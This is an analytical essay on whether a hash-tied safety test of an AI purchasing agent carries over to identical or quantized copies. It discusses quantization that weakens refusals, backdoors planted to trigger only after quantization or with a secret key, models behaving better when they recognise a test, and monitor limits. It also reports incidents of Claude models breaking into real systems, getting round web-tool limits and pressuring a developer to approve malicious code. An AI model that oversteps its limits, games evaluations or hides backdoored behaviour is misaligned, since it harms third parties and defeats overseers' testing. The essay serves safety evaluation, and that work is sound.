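To test whether the pattern of the errors matters, Kaya shuffled the round-to-nearest errors within each group of 64 weights. The three shuffled copies of Llama complied with jailbreak prompts 7.3, 1.0 and 6.0 points less often than the original, compared with 10.3 for the real 4-bit copy. Three copies with random noise of the same overall size complied 6.5, 0.3 and 0.8 points more often than the original. When Kaya halved the real errors, the model's predictions on ordinary text hardly changed, but it still complied 5.8 points less often. Six random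 copies are too few to show the full range of possible effects, but they do show that errors of the same size can affect refusals differently.

Many individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. Llama's Q4_K_M copy had no significant overall shift, but the verdict on its answer changed for 11.5% of the prompts. If the laboratory cares about one particular order, the original's result on it may not hold for the copy, even when their overall rates agree.

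### Agents with the same score but different errors

Tests of whole agents often find that quantization changes the final score little. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of models running customer-service agents for a shop or a telephone company, across ten combinations of model and task. No 4-bit version had a significantly different score from its 16-bit counterpart, and 8-bit quantization had little effect on scores or errors.

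In two of the ten combinations, however, the 4-bit agent made significantly more errors during the tasks. The larger increase was for Gemma-4-31B on the telephone tasks, where the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%, while its score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%. The 16-bit version also made almost all of these mistakes, but less often. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, so the agent usually had time to recover. When Jang and colleagues counted only the tasks completed with at most two failed calls, the gap between the versions grew to 16.7 points.

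This matters for the purchasing agent because, although a failed catalog search wastes only a few seconds, a payment to the wrong supplier may be hard to reverse. A test that records only whether the gloves arrive could miss a large increase in failed calls.

Quantization can also change how a programming agent works without significantly lowering its score. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave 115 competition problems to four models, three times each, and found no significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits. The smallest model, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, solved 27 problems across the three rounds at full precision, 17 of them without running its code first. Its AWQ copy solved 25 and ran its code first for all of them. After GPTQ quantization, the share of problems on which another model, Devstral, made a valid tool call fell from 8.7% to 1.2%.

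The result can even depend on how the agents are scored. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, measured how well 8-bit and 4-bit agents recovered when a tool failed temporarily. With one prompt, the 4-bit Llama agent's recovery rate was 17.5 points higher when Hu scored each version only on the tasks it could do without a tool failure. On the tasks that both could do, there was no difference. When Hu scored the whole process, the 8-bit agent was 28.3 points better. The whole-process score is the most relevant to the laboratory, which needs an agent that can place the order as well as recover from failures.

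Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models on tool-use tasks in Polish. Their success rates fell sharply between 3-bit and 2-bit quantization, from 72% to 4%, from 46% to 15% and from 22% to 1%. They also failed in different ways. The largest model mostly made up an answer at once, while a smaller related model kept going for thousands of tokens. A safeguard designed for one kind of failure could therefore miss the other.

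### Models that misbehave only when quantized

All of these changes were accidental. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone can also deliberately prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once a user quantizes it. A follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (2025), found the same weakness in the widely used GGUF formats.

Later work has focused on repairs. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes a small correction to the full-precision weights so that the quantized copy stays close to the harmless original. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, leave the quantized weights unchanged and add an adapter that restores part of the full-precision computation. On three of their models, the manipulated quantized copies carried out more than 80% of harmful requests before the repair and less than 4% after its most complete version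 was applied. A defender can use ReQOR without knowing whether anyone has tampered with the model, but it relies on the full-precision version behaving well.

This gives the laboratory a reason not to dismiss a mismatch as a harmless side effect of compression. The agent could misbehave even if the reviewer tested the full-precision model thoroughly and an honest operator quantized it with non-malicious software. A repair also produces new weights or a new adapter, which the reviewer's hash doesn't cover.

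### When a test of the original applies to a copy

If the copy's tensors equal the original's, and the tokenizer, message template and other settings also match, the laboratory can rely on the reviewer's consent test as much as it could for the original files. The same is true after an exact conversion if the verifier has compared the values at 32 bits. Anyone can make the comparison if the model's weights are public, and a TEE could compute and sign the tensor hash if they are secret.

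If the conversion rounded the weights, a signed record such as Chantasantitam and colleagues' quantization statement shows where the copy came from. Sharif proposes a similar record that also includes a hash of the conversion tool and each layer's largest error and average squared error. Verifiers would reject copies whose errors were too large. This could expose crude tampering, but Kaya's shuffled copies had exactly the same error figures as the unshuffled copy, yet complied with different shares of the jailbreak prompts. An attested conversion therefore rules out a different model or further training, but it doesn't show that the copy will still ask for consent.

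If the weights are public and the quantization method is repeatable, the laboratory doesn't need the signature, because it can quantize the original itself and compare the result with the operator's copy. For AWQ or GPTQ, it would also need the sample text that the operator used.

Without a record or the original weights, similarity is weaker evidence of where a copy came from. Cisco and the company VAIL compared models by their weights and behavior. Qwen models made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalog but 20.9% of the closest matches to Nvidia models built on Qwen's weights. That is enough to prompt an investigation but not to identify a particular copy, and Cisco says such a resemblance doesn't prove that one model was derived from another.

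A quantized copy therefore needs a fresh test, particularly at 4 bits or fewer. The reviewer should give the same orders to the original and the copy, and record failed tool calls as well as outcomes. If the original asks for consent on all 200 test orders, the copy would have to fail to ask on at least six for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The laboratory shouldn't wait for six failures, since a single order placed without consent could cost it $8,000.

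Recent results for 8-bit copies are reassuring enough that a shorter test may be enough for low-risk work, although *Q-resafe* found some loss of safety. For the purchasing agent, the best arrangement is for the reviewer to test the exact 4-bit copy that the operator plans to run and publish its hash as another reference value. The laboratory's software could then accept either version, each with its own test result.

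## What a safety evaluation tied to a hash supports

Suppose the reviewer runs a larger test on the purchasing agent, in which the approved copy handles 3,000 simulated orders above $5,000 and asks for consent every time. A TEE signs the result together with the hashes of the weights, the prompt and the test. A hundred laboratories use copies with the same weights and prompt hashes. None has tested its own copy, and each wants to rely on the reviewer's result.

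### The carry-over argument

The laboratories reason that the configuration the reviewer ran passed test *E* and the live agent has the same configuration, so the live agent would do as well on *E*. Ristea and Mavroudis likewise divide safety claims into the claim that some tested configuration had a property and the claim that later users are reaching that configuration.

Matching hashes show only that the deployed agent has the same weights and prompt as the evaluated one. The settings, scaffold, tools and memory need to be checked separately. A quantized copy has a different hash and needs its own test.

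Even with identical configurations, it is the failure rate that carries over, not the score. If the agent skips consent on a share *p* of orders like those in *E*, independently each time, it gets through *n* orders without a failure with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent that fails on 0.5% of orders has about a 37% chance of completing 200 orders without a failure. So even if the reviewer's copy got a perfect score, an identical copy would fail at least once in about 63% of repeat tests.

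Flaws carry over too. If the approved agent will split a large order when a supplier suggests it, all hundred copies will probably do so, and a supplier who discovers this can exploit every laboratory in the same week.

The laboratories want to conclude more than that their agents would pass *E*. Each stronger conclusion needs more evidence:

| Conclusion about the live agent | What it needs besides the signed result |
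|---|---|
| It would do as well on *E* | The same configuration |
| It rarely skips consent on orders like those in *E* | Enough independent test orders |
| It rarely skips consent in real use | Real orders that resemble the test orders, and an agent that acts the same when nobody is testing it |
| It is safe | Similar evidence about every other serious harm, such as leaking payment details |
| It is honest | Evidence that its reports match what it found and did, even when nobody could catch a false one |

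An agent could ask for consent on all 3,000 orders and still falsely tell the laboratory that the cheaper supplier had sold out. A test of honesty would have to compare the agent's statements with a record of what it read and did. But somebody checks every case in a test, so the test is only indirect evidence of what the agent reports when nobody checks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much else a company may need to argue. The report concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its case that catastrophic harm is unlikely rests on eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. For the latter claim alone, Anthropic gives four arguments, only one of which is its assessment of the current models' alignment.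 The others draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and how the company trained the current models.

### The failure rate after 3,000 clean orders

An agent with a perfect score can still have a failure rate above zero. To find how far above, set the chance of a perfect score to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

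The reviewer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, because if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Test orders, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million similar orders at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 14,900 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
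| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A thousand $8,000 orders placed without consent would total $8 million. The true number could be far lower, but the test can't show that.

The calculation assumes independent trials. If the reviewer wrote only 100 different orders and ran each 30 times at temperature 0, most repeats would give the same answer. The test would then provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, and the bound would be about 3%.

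It also assumes that real orders are like the test orders. Suppose a share *q* of them are of a kind that the test left out, such as orders in a foreign currency. The agent might fail on all of these, so the most anyone can say about the overall rate is that

failure rate ≤ (1 − *q*) × 0.1% + *q*

If 1% of real orders are of the missing kind, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, or 11,000 failures in a million orders, because the test gives no bound on failures among orders of that kind. Even with a million test orders of the old kind, the bound would stay just above 1%.

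Published scores also have a margin of error, which a signature does not reduce. Schnabl and colleagues measured a 2.4% toxicity rate for their 4-bit model, based on 12 toxic replies out of 500. With so few toxic replies, the true rate on such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.1%. The 16-bit model's rate was 2.6%, a difference of one reply.

### A filter that ran and still missed cases

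Jin and colleagues' Proof-of-Guardrail system detected all simulated tampering. But the safety filter it attested caught only 54% of the unsafe cases in a set of chatbot conversations and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones.

These two figures might carry over to similar conversations, but others from the same test, such as the 59% of warnings that were correct, would not. Suppose that in live use only 1% of a million messages are unsafe. The filter would catch 5,400 of the 10,000 unsafe messages but also flag about 109,000 safe ones, so only about 5% of its warnings would be correct. The filter would have the same hash and error rates in both settings, but an operator who expected most live warnings to be correct would be wrong.

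The tampering tests also did not include a swap of the filter's model, Llama Guard 3, by the outside service that ran it. The program in the TEE called the model through that service, and the attestation covered the code that made the call but not the model's weights. If the service had switched to a weaker model under the same name, all of the hashes would still have matched.

Publishing the filter's code lets users check it, but also lets a dishonest developer practice getting past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent whose developer finds a way past the filter and then presents a valid proof alongside misleading advice. They recommend that users accept proofs only for filters that researchers have tested widely, so users again depend on the quality of those tests.

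### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Some behavior in the weights may not show up in any practical number of test orders. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that this can happen with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model is accurate on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details.

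In their definition, a backdoor consists of a model *h̃* and a procedure that uses the key to turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ such that

*h̃*(*x*′) ≠ *h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish *h̃* from a model that the company trained honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in two main settings:

| What the tester can do | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
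|---|---|---|
| Send inputs and read the outputs | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| Read all the weights and the training data | Certain small networks built on random numbers | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are infeasible to solve |

The proof for a tester who only sends inputs uses digital signatures. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce, so random testing has practically no chance of finding one. The laboratory can hardly reject the assumption behind this, because its own hash check also depends on a function that nobody can reverse.

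To get past a tester who can read everything, the dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Even a proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data would not reveal the tampering unless someone also checked where the random numbers came from.

These results have limits. Goldwasser and colleagues did not look for backdoors in models on sale, and they assume a dishonest trainer. The signature method is not designed to hide its extra machinery from someone who reads the weights. The stronger result covers networks whose random first layer stays fixed. Developers usually train every layer, and whether the backdoor could be made to survive that remained an open question.

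An outsider who can only slip bad examples into the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for triggering a backdoor reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. If the model can learn the rule from the examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was hard.

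This helps a defender who has already collected examples of the trigger, perhaps after an incident, but not a reviewer who has never seen one. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover a trainer who tampers with the random numbers or writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

A hash's value to the laboratory depends on when the backdoor was added. If someone adds it after the review, the weights hash changes and the laboratory's software rejects the agent. If it was already there when the reviewer ran the 3,000 orders, the agent would have passed, and every later match confirms that the backdoor is still present. Further training might not remove it, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can build a network that ordinary training leaves unchanged. A payment program that blocks large orders placed without consent would still stop those orders, even if the agent had a backdoor.

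### Models that recognize a test

An agent can behave better in a test than in use without anyone having planted that behavior. It may notice signs that the situation is artificial, such as invented company names or a website with only three pages, and act more carefully.

Let *r* be the share of test orders that the agent recognizes as tests, and suppose that it never fails on those. If it skips consent on a share *p* of the orders it takes to be real, its failure rate in the test is (1 − *r*)*p*. A perfect score on 3,000 orders bounds this product at 0.1%, so

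*p* ≤ 0.1% / (1 − *r*)

An agent that recognized half of the test orders could have a real failure rate of 0.2%. If it recognized 95% of them, the rate could be 2%, and if it recognized them all, the test would give no bound. The reviewer would need to know *r*, which is hard to measure because an agent can recognize a test without mentioning it.

People with close access to current models take the problem seriously. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would engage in sabotage. Its main disagreement was about the alignment tests. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened their results, and it knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Neither document gives a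 value for *r*.

A dispute over Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to establish afterwards why a model behaved well in an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave the model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model pressured a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated.

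If training explains the improvement, it should carry over to real use of the same weights. If the model's awareness of being tested explains it, much of the improvement may disappear in real use. The hash of the newer weights would be the same in either case.

A short test can easily miss a failure that occurred in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent and alike, a tester who did the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who did it five times would have had a 31% chance. These results also don't apply directly to every product with these weights, because the institute tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights.

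Awareness of a test might also make a model less careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking evaluations. The models were told the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that believed it was in a simulation would have had less reason to be careful.

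### Known weights, unsettled safety

Anthropic trains its own models and knows which version it is running, so it knows more about a model's identity than any customer could learn from a hash. Even with that knowledge, Anthropic has not settled whether its models are safe.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that a site kept behind a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal, but it cut off live web access for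 its internal evaluations as a precaution, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The purchasing agent's spending limit is a similar restriction. An agent that uses a link shortener to get past a limit on its tools might also split an order to get past its spending limit.

Later that month, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training convinced them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that the public version leaves out made them think Anthropic's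 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. None of the disagreement was about which models the report covered. The reassurance came mostly from what the models could not yet do, so it applies to copies of those models but is little evidence about a more capable successor.

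Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. The purchasing agent's developer could create the same uncertainty on a small scale by training the model on orders much like the reviewer's. The agent's perfect score might then show only that it had learned to handle that kind of order.

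### Why exact identity still helps

The reviewer's test is still worth much more to a laboratory that knows its agent is the one that took it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the operator has switched to a cheaper model that skips consent on 5% of orders. Even if the approved agent's rate is only 0.1%, the laboratory's overall risk per order is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

A check that rules out a switch to another model cuts the risk to 0.1%. Further tests of the approved model could not do that, since most of the risk comes from the other model.

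If a laboratory tests a live agent that has no hash, the operator could replace the agent afterward, and the laboratory would have to repeat the test without knowing whether anything had changed. With a hash, the laboratory can see when the weights or prompt change and repeat the test then.

A matching hash also lets laboratories combine their evidence. If ten laboratories each run 300 orders without a failure, each can put an upper bound of about 1% on its own agent's failure rate. If they know they all tested the same configuration on similar orders, they can pool the 3,000 trials and lower the bound to about 0.1%. A laboratory that finds a failure can also publish the hash, so the others can check immediately whether they run the same agent.

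After an accident, knowing which model was running helps investigators establish what went wrong. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the model driving at the time had passed an audit. Investigators would then have reason to examine the audit and every other car with that model, because the audit had approved a model that later crashed. The proof wouldn't show that the car drove well. If the hashes didn't match, investigators would first ask who had changed the model.

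One of Anthropic's four hacking incidents, from January 2026, involved "an early version" of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident's relevance to the released model depends partly on how much the weights changed before release. Matching hashes would show that the two versions were the same, but if the hashes differed, someone would still have to find out whether the later training had corrected the behavior.

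### Broader and continuing tests

The reviewer could improve the test most easily by adding more kinds of order. Including the foreign-currency orders would fill a gap that no number of ordinary orders could. People who try to make the agent fail would find other gaps, including some that nobody had thought to sample. Their success rate would not estimate the failure rate in normal use, because they choose the hardest cases they can, but the operator can fix each failure they find before a supplier exploits it.

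Checking live orders deals with two more of the problems. Real orders have the right mix by definition, and the agent can't behave better in the test than in use when they are the same thing. For the consent rule, a program can compare every payment with the record of consent. For a subtler failure, such as an unreasonable choice of supplier, a person or another model has to judge, and will miss some cases. If the monitor catches a share *k* of failures and raises no alarm over *n* orders, the bound becomes roughly

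*p* ≤ 3 / (*kn*)

Jin and colleagues' filter caught 54% of unsafe messages. If a monitor caught the same share of an agent's failures, 3,000 orders without an alarm would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.18%, instead of the 0.1% for a monitor that caught every failure.

Anthropic's search for hacking incidents shows how much a monitor can miss. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because the scan left out a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

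Four in 481 million isn't a failure rate that anyone should apply to hacking evaluations. The first pass looked for signs of internet access and found none in most of the transcripts, so most of those sessions probably gave the model no chance to break into a real system. The laboratory would make the same mistake if it counted thousands of orders for $40 boxes of gloves as evidence about consent for orders above $5,000.

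Time in use is also evidence, though weaker than it seems. In its March review, METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. At the time, nobody had noticed the January incident with the early version. That incident happened in an evaluation, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use, but it shows that an incident can go unnoticed for months even at the company that ran the model.

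METR also recommended deeper study of models' awareness of being tested and of cases where a model's written reasoning hides its misalignment. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can judge their conclusions. For the purchasing agent, that would mean publishing the types of order tested, the failures and how the reviewer counted them, while keeping some orders secret for the next test.

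The hash also lets a reviewer act on the results of continuing tests. If monitoring shows that an agent in one laboratory placed an $8,000 order without consent, the reviewer can withdraw approval from that pair of hashes. Software at the other 99 laboratories would then reject the agent the next time it checked the reviewer's list, even if nobody yet knew why the first agent failed.
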